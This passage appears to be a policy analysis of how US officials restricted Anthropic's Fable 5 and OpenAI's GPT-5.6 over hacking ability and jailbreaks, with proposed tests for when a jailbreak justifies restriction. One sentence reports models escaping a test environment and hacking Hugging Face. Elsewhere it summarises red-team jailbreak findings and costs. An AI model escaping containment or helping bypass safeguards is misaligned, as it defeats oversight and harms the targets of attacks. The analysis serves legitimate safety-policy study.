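Anthropic also had an easier job because it had to block only one kind of request, while OpenAI had to block several methods that each worked on many requests. Fort's warning about blocking individual attacks applies to Anthropic too.

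Anthropic has not said whether it fixed the partial jailbreak that AISI found in Fable 5. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so Fable 5.1 could still have less severe jailbreaks.

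## Did the US government treat OpenAI by the same rule?

The US government had the same broad aim in both cases but responded to the jailbreaks differently. It worried that the public would get Mythos-level hacking help, and it limited access to both companies' models until officials were satisfied. It asked OpenAI to limit access before launch because of what GPT-5.6 could do, and it imposed a legal order on Anthropic after launch because of a reported jailbreak. It issued no order against OpenAI when AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 became public. OpenAI's cooperation and the timing of the findings probably explain most of the difference, but officials have not explained it.

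### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It said the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

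Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also involved, and discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model. The technology site Techopedia gives a stronger account, saying Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without prior approval. Altman would have had good reason to take a warning seriously, because Lutnick had sent Anthropic the export-control order 12 days earlier.

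The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted companies with such powerful models to have adequate safeguards. Neither account says a jailbreak prompted the request.

OpenAI went along with the request but objected to it. Altman told employees in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI also argued publicly that such a process keeps the best tools from the defenders and businesses that need them, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. But OpenAI also justified a phased release on the grounds that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, so it might have started cautiously even without the request.

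It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear customers before they could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI told them that it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government. Officials were deciding who got access if they could reject names, but OpenAI still made the choice if they could only comment.

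### What the executive order provided for

OpenAI linked the limited preview to President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The agencies were to set the threshold using classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models passed it.

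Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model was covered. It could then give officials up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to trusted partners, such as banks and power companies, and work with officials to choose those partners.

Officials had argued for weeks about how strict the system should be. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some had publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines in the United States. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

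The staggered release of GPT-5.6 looked like an early version of this framework because OpenAI showed officials the model in advance and gave a few partners access first. But the framework was not due until 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*), so OpenAI had no finished procedure to follow.

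The request also went further than the order because OpenAI had to wait to release GPT-5.6 to the public after its trusted partners already had it, with no fixed end date. The 30 days in the order come before trusted partners get a model, and the order sets no waiting period between their access and the public's.

The Commerce Department also played a larger role than the order gave it. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the framework, and requires them only to consult Commerce. BGR Group notes that the May draft lacked even the consultation requirement. For GPT-5.6, the commerce secretary personally spoke to Altman, and his department's testing office, CAISI, examined the model.

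### Did the government approve the launch?

On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. CAISI had done more testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. OpenAI announced that night that it would release all three GPT-5.6 models on Thursday 9 July.

Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) described the rollout as approved by the Commerce Department but said Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report. The claim therefore depends on one unnamed source.

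A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the government had raised no objections.

These accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI probably needed no legal permission, but it waited until officials had finished their tests and were content for it to go ahead. Most people would call that approval, the word Lutnick had used about Fable 5 a week earlier.

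The White House official also overstated the executive order's protection by saying that it bars mandatory licensing of AI releases. The order states only that nothing in its section on the framework authorises such a system, and another section preserves departments' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department had just used one of those powers to require a licence from Anthropic. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it could not be sure that refusing would have no consequences.

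### What happened after AISI's findings came out?

As of early December 2026, no export-control directive against OpenAI is publicly known to have followed the Sol jailbreaks. The Commerce Department can send such orders privately, but a ban like the one on Fable 5 would have been obvious because foreign users would have lost access to Sol. Instead, OpenAI released an updated Sol in ChatGPT in August with the same safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. No order is known to have followed OpenAI's July disclosure either, which said that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) describes that incident in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*.

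### Did US officials know about the jailbreaks?

No public evidence shows that Commerce or CAISI had AISI's results before the launch. The results almost certainly existed by then, because OpenAI describes several rounds of testing, and AISI could hardly have completed them in the two days after Axios reported the green light.

CAISI also had a good chance to ask about them, because OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer its questions. But Axios's report on the approval does not mention AISI, and the June system card, which officials could read during the preview, contains no AISI jailbreak results.

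OpenAI has published little about CAISI's work on GPT-5.6. The contents list of *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's system card for the previous model, includes sections on CAISI's and AISI's evaluations of that model's hacking abilities. The GPT-5.6 card has a section on AISI's evaluation but none on CAISI's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards or only measured what the model could do.

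Neither Commerce nor CAISI appears to have commented publicly on AISI's findings since. Reuters contacted the department and the White House outside business hours about the launch, and neither responded, according to the story in the Cyprus Mail.

If officials knew about the jailbreaks, they accepted the public release of a model that specialists had jailbroken in every round of testing, so they cannot have believed that every serious jailbreak justifies a ban. If they didn't know, they ended the restrictions without some of the most important evidence about the safeguards.

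### Concern, trigger and method

The two cases look more alike or less alike depending on which part of the government's response is compared.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Public access to Mythos-level hacking ability | The same |
| Trigger | A jailbreak reported after launch | The model's ability, before launch |
| Method | A legal order, with penalties for violating it | A request |
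| Length of restriction | 18 days | 13 days |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then approved US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
| What preceded its end | A new classifier, new commitments and reviews by several agencies | More testing and meetings |

The Center for AI Safety wrote that the request to OpenAI reportedly arose from cybersecurity worries similar to those behind the controls on Anthropic. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China was using the Fable 5 jailbreak, but no similar suspicion about GPT-5.6 has been reported.

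The US government became stricter in the two weeks between the cases. Officials acted against Fable 5 only after they heard about the jailbreak, but they wanted to hold back GPT-5.6 because of its ability alone, before anyone had reported a problem with it.

Because of the difference in method, OpenAI could plan its launch around the request and keep serving its partners, while Anthropic had to shut down models that people were already using. Anthropic also risked prosecution if it got the details wrong.

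### Would the Fable 5 rule have applied to GPT-5.6?

The events of June suggest that the government restricts a model with Mythos-level ability when a trusted source reports that the public can get around its safeguards, but the developer does not quickly fix the gap or withdraw the model.

According to Axios's source, GPT-5.6 met the first condition. Whether it met the second is less clear. AISI is a government body with a strong reputation, but its testers had inside information about the safeguards, so they did not show that ordinary users could jailbreak the model too. OpenAI probably avoided the third condition by working on the reported jailbreaks before launch.

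The government may therefore have applied the same rule to both companies and judged that OpenAI met it. But it seems to have accepted weaker evidence of a fix from OpenAI, which published no block rate like the one Anthropic gave for its new classifier. CAISI may have checked OpenAI's fixes privately, but neither organization has said so.

### OpenAI accepted limits before the launch

One explanation for the difference is that the government had already restricted GPT-5.6. Officials had time to examine the model while only a few partners could use it, so they had less need for an emergency order. They heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak when that model was already available to anyone.

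This explains why OpenAI received a request in June, but not why nothing happened in July. The limited preview ended the day OpenAI disclosed AISI's findings. From then on, the public could look for similar jailbreaks in Sol, as they could have in Fable 5.

The US government helped red-team Fable 5 before launch and still restricted it three days after launch, so early testing did not protect Anthropic. The early restrictions on GPT-5.6 would better explain the difference in treatment if officials had learned of AISI's jailbreaks during the preview and judged them acceptable.

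### OpenAI cooperated

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios. It then delayed its launch, shared its partners' names and sent experts to Washington. Officials say that Anthropic, by contrast, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5.

This is probably the best single explanation, because it fits both the request and the order. If the government can get what it wants by asking, it has little reason to use a legal power that many lawyers think is doubtful.

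But the companies faced different choices. Officials asked OpenAI to delay a public release, whereas they asked Anthropic to withdraw, reportedly within 90 minutes, a product that people were already using. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the problem. Nobody has reported that officials asked OpenAI to fix AISI's jailbreaks or take Sol offline, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have agreed.

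A company's cooperation with the government is also weak evidence that its model is safe. A universal jailbreak is equally useful to a criminal whether or not the developer cooperates with the Commerce Department. Officials may still be reasonable to trust a cooperative company more if they expect it to report new problems and respond quickly.

### CAISI had tested the model

Officials may have been less worried about AISI's findings because their own experts at CAISI had examined GPT-5.6. CAISI could have seen safeguard details that OpenAI left out of its system card, and it may have concluded that the remaining jailbreaks were too hard to find or too limited to justify a ban.

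There is little public evidence for this explanation. Axios's source said that CAISI did the testing but not what it tested or found. The explanation also doesn't fit Fable 5 well, because Anthropic says CAISI later praised even that model's original safeguards. If that is accurate, a good verdict from CAISI cannot explain why the two models were treated differently. Such a verdict might have changed the outcome in June if officials had asked for it before they sent the order.

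### AISI's jailbreaks were harder to find

Anyone could have used Amazon's method, which was to ask Fable 5 to repair some code. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 came from specialists with inside information, who reported them privately to OpenAI before the public launch. Officials could reasonably have seen Amazon's method as a security hole and AISI's findings as a successful safety test.

The government's other decisions fit this explanation fairly well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. AISI had found a partial one in Fable 5 as well. None of its findings on the three models is known to have led to a US order.

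This weakens the charge that officials excused AISI's findings only when they concerned OpenAI. But the evidence is limited, because GPT-5.5 was less capable than Mythos 5. Fable 5 was also public for only three days before the order, so officials may not have had time to respond to AISI's result.

But the risk also depends on what a jailbreak produces, and what Amazon obtained seems to have been much less dangerous. If officials cared mainly about harm, they had to compare an easy method with modest results to difficult methods with potentially serious results. They have not published such a comparison.

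### The policy was changing

By July, the government may have moved from trying to stop jailbreaks to managing them. Its agreement with Anthropic on 30 June set out how the company would report serious jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that officials and AI companies were working on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A company that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release. The Center for AI Safety cited the Financial Times's report that CAISI and the NSA would help set and monitor the standards.

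Under such a policy, OpenAI's response to AISI was close to what officials wanted. The company let outside experts attack the model, worked on what they found and planned more tests.

The dates make this explanation less convincing. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its release while the order against Anthropic was still in force, so officials were using requests and legal orders at the same time. They had not finished the new standards either. In its report on the green light, Axios wrote that the government and companies were still negotiating access case by case. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security was still defending the Anthropic order in July.

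### Relations with Anthropic were already bad

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months over military use of its models and foreign access to Mythos. goniomma's *Banned for fixing bugs* (2026), a short news digest, says sources told Axios the order came from "personality differences" with the administration rather than a real technical threat. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand summary of anonymous claims, but Kahn also thought Anthropic could arguably have avoided the crisis with a different political communications strategy.

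OpenAI was trying to build a closer relationship with the US government. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, and he considers it no coincidence that this could improve the company's standing with the administration. Nothing suggests that the discussions affected the release of GPT-5.6.

Hostility to Anthropic alone cannot explain the administration's actions, because it also restricted OpenAI, with which it had better relations, and it settled with Anthropic in less than three weeks. On 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview began, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations. For a few days, both companies' strongest new models were available only to customers that officials had approved or at least been told about.

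The government's bad relations with Anthropic more likely affected how it acted than whether it worried about the model. If officials had trusted Anthropic, they might have given it several days to fix the jailbreak, which could have made the order unnecessary.

### A double standard or one policy?

Callahan saw a "policy asymmetry" in the government's decision to restrict Fable 5 but tolerate jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that might be more severe. This fairly describes the outcome. But to show that officials favoured OpenAI, critics would need evidence that the officials knew about AISI's findings and would have acted on similar findings about Anthropic. AISI's earlier result on Fable 5 gives some reason to doubt that they would have acted.

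Other observers saw the same policy in both cases. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the intervention against OpenAI "mirrored" the directive to Anthropic. Techopedia described the process as different but the pressure as the same. Axios's source said the request to OpenAI was simply what happened to models of that calibre.

These observers are right about access to powerful models, because the government delayed or interrupted public use of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. But their argument concerns the June restrictions and does not explain why a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to an order against its developer, while several universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol led to no known action against OpenAI.

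Some critics objected to the whole system more than to the treatment of either company. Roytburg and Nolan quoted Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who said the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the US had operated an informal licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or transparency. Kahn also said the government was in effect licensing frontier models while officially denying it, and that officials appeared to be making up the rules as they went along.

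Their criticism holds even if officials treated both companies in good faith. Without published criteria or an appeal process, a company that suspects discrimination has no standard to cite, and the government cannot easily prove that it was consistent.

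## Can a jailbreak serve as a fair test for restricting a model?

A jailbreak alone is a poor reason to restrict a model, because skilled testers can find one in almost any model. It is more useful as evidence of how well a model's safeguards block access to its dangerous abilities. A regulator could ask how much a jailbreak unblocks, what it adds to the tools attackers already have, how hard it is to find, how quickly the developer fixes it, and whether the developer can catch people using it. Under three of these five tests, a regulator would probably have restricted GPT-5.6 but not Fable 5, and only the test of repair speed favors restricting Fable 5 instead. No US measure since June is known to have adopted any of the five.

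### Anthropic's argument

On the day of the export-control order, Anthropic argued that restricting models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every leading developer. It said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks.

The argument somewhat overstates what the government did. Officials seem to have worried only about models with hacking abilities at or above the level of Mythos, so their rule would not have applied to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. But it could have stopped the strongest new model from each company, and more models will reach that level over time.

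Halting releases is a bad result only if the models are safe enough to release, and Anthropic accepts that some may not be. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it added that the rules should apply equally to all leading developers. Its disagreement with the government was therefore about what evidence should justify a block.

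### How common are jailbreaks?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

The team took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The time also varied by type of request, and the same model could take five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

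Davies credited the progress to companies' investment in safeguards. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), according to the summary of the talk. A regulator can therefore expect safeguards to improve if developers spend money on them, but not simply because models become more capable.

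AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which took six hours to develop, fits this record. OpenAI released the model even though AISI could not check the final fixes. The version AISI received had a configuration problem, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

AISI also jailbroke GPT-5.6, a later model. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than Sol, including on longer tasks. But OpenAI repeated in Astra's system card that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks.

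*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Simple disguises for the requests almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

In July, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as hacking or biology.

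| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, or $24 for hacking alone |

The government interrupted or delayed the releases of Fable 5 and Sol, which were better defended against jailbreaks than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it had restricted models only because they were easy to jailbreak, it would have started with Grok and Gemini.

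AISI had already found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so FAR.AI's failure to find one in Sol shows only that its attacks did not work. FAR.AI's estimates assume a low-effort attacker who uses its automated tools, and it withheld some attacks. It published the results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, so they may not apply to the version the government restricted.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that banning models with known jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases. Such a ban would also apply equally to a model that costs $24 to break and one that takes experts days to break.

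### Why a government might still act

A jailbreak is more dangerous when the model is more capable, so one that gave full access to Astra would be worse than the same jailbreak of Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not complete an attack on a well-protected browser by itself, but Astra could. OpenAI reported that Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page.

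Better safeguards can offset the greater harm a stronger model could do, but only up to a point. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many requests as Sol did. If each of Astra's failures did ten times as much damage, its total risk would be about twice Sol's. The tenfold figure is invented and the calculation ignores other safeguards, but it shows why a regulator might reasonably accept a weakness in one model and not in a stronger one. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections.

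Narrow jailbreaks can matter too. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, evaluators may raise a jailbreak's rating if it produces a new, critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method is narrow or unreliable. OpenAI prioritizes reusable attacks on Astra but also tracks single-task failures that could enable an important step in a severe attack.

Criminals do use jailbreaks. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

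A government that hears about a jailbreak may also have to decide whether to restrict the model before anyone knows how serious the jailbreak is. If it waits for a full assessment, attackers may use the jailbreak first. If it acts at once, it may needlessly take a useful product from millions of people. A needless restriction is the easier mistake to reverse, because the government can restore access later but can't undo a successful attack on a hospital.

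This is a good argument for a short emergency suspension, but a weaker one for a suspension with no end date. Anthropic said on the day of the Fable 5 order that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Officials could have checked this important claim quickly by giving GPT-5.5 the same code. A fairer emergency power would expire after a few days unless the government published at least a summary of its technical reasons.

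### Five alternative tests

The table shows how a ban on any known jailbreak and five more specific tests might have applied to the two models. The Fable 5 entries are based on Amazon's method, which led to the order, except in the row on expert time, which uses AISI's attack. The thresholds are illustrative because no regulator has set any.

| Restrict the model if... | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Models restricted |
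|---|---|---|---|
| it has any known jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Both |
| one jailbreak works on most hacking requests | No | Yes | GPT-5.6 |
| the jailbreak adds ability beyond other public models | No | Probably | Probably GPT-5.6 |
| experts can find a universal jailbreak within two days | Probably not | Yes | Probably GPT-5.6 |
| the developer takes more than a week to block a reported jailbreak | Yes | Unclear | Fable 5, perhaps both |
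| the developer has no system for catching misuse after release | No | No | Neither |

Testing for **breadth** has a sound basis because a serious attack takes many steps and a broad jailbreak can help with all of them. AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 could have come close to the threshold, but AISI has not published the share of requests the jailbreak unblocked.

The test would also have restricted GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks too, so its warning about halting all releases could later apply to this test. To avoid that, a regulator would have to consider something else along with the jailbreak's breadth, such as how dangerous the model is.

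A test of added ability comes closest to measuring harm, since it is based on what an attacker gains. Fable 5 would have passed because weaker models could reproduce what Amazon found. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed because its jailbreaks seemed to preserve the model's skills, and it was at least slightly better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

A regulator could conclude that Mythos Preview added a great deal of ability or none, depending on the benchmark. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert hacking tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on ExploitBench, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview scored about twice as high as GPT-5.5.

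The regulator would also have to decide whether to count other jailbroken models among the tools attackers already have. If it did, one company's weak safeguards would make every other company's jailbreaks look less serious. If it didn't, it might restrict a model for giving help that attackers could get elsewhere for $24.

One possible test is how much expert time it takes to jailbreak a model. Developers can do better on it by improving their safeguards, which don't have to be perfect to pass. Anthropic had set itself a goal of this kind for Fable 5. AISI had not found a universal jailbreak of that model after about two days, but it often needed only hours for GPT-5.6.

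Those times are not directly comparable, and Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". A fair test would give the same experts the same information about each model. FAR.AI's cost estimates come closer to this, and a $14,000 threshold would have restricted neither Fable 5 nor Sol.

The threshold would also need regular review. Davies said that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress, so safeguards that take two days to break this year might take two hours next year.

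A test based on how quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak resembles what officials seem to have demanded in June. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order, so it would have failed a one-week deadline but met a 30-day one. OpenAI has not said how long its fixes for AISI's jailbreaks took, so its result is unclear.

Because blocking one prompt can leave the underlying problem in place, someone independent would have to try similar prompts after the repair.

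The regulator would also need to know when the developer received the report. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who in July had described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. The researcher said a jailbreak still worked and that Anthropic did not answer emails about it. This is one person's account, but it illustrates why a regulator could not rely only on a company's record of its repairs. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock.

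Both companies would have passed a simple test of whether a developer monitors its model after release. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts and can ban them.

A system that looks sound on paper may still miss real attackers. OpenAI warns that users can combine individually acceptable steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful operation. A better test would measure how often and how quickly a company catches hired testers who behave like criminals. Neither company appears to have published such figures for these models.

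### Combining the tests

None of the five tests is enough by itself. A jailbreak that works on every hacking request is not very dangerous if the model is bad at hacking, and a powerful one may do little damage if the developer catches its users within minutes. The most defensible rule would require the regulator to show that a jailbreak gives attackers substantial new ability and that the developer can't contain it quickly. Breadth and expert time would help the regulator estimate how many people could use the jailbreak to do serious harm.

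Anthropic's draft scale combines four scores for a jailbreak into a severity rating from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. But it does not set a level at which a government should restrict a model. Anthropic compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of ordinary software flaws but also does not determine whether a product should stay on the market.

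The companies may agree on a scale before the government does, since OpenAI said in September that it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. A shared scale would make cases easier to compare, but the companies would help write the test for their own products.

FAR.AI proposes starting instead from its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand because other developers already use defences against them. Developers can therefore realistically meet the standard, and it gives weaker developers a clear target. However, it does not measure how dangerous a model would be if someone broke its safeguards. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use the standard when deciding which models to buy and which to test most closely.

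### Have later US measures adopted a test?

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

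Such audits could help with two of the five tests. Auditors could use company records to check how quickly a developer fixed reported jailbreaks and whether it acted on suspicious accounts. Someone would have to attack the model to judge how broad a jailbreak is or how much ability it adds. The reported commitments do not specify what kind of jailbreak should delay or end a release.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three bills before Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would give the government clearer authority than it had in June, but none is reported to set a threshold for when a jailbreak justifies restricting a model.

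- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model, but developers might still not know in advance which weaknesses would lead it to do so.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator could have considered AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before the public launch, if it knew about them. Amazon found its method after Fable 5 was public, so approval before release would not have settled that case.
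- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have a better chance of learning about results like AISI's while the developer was still working on a fix. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.
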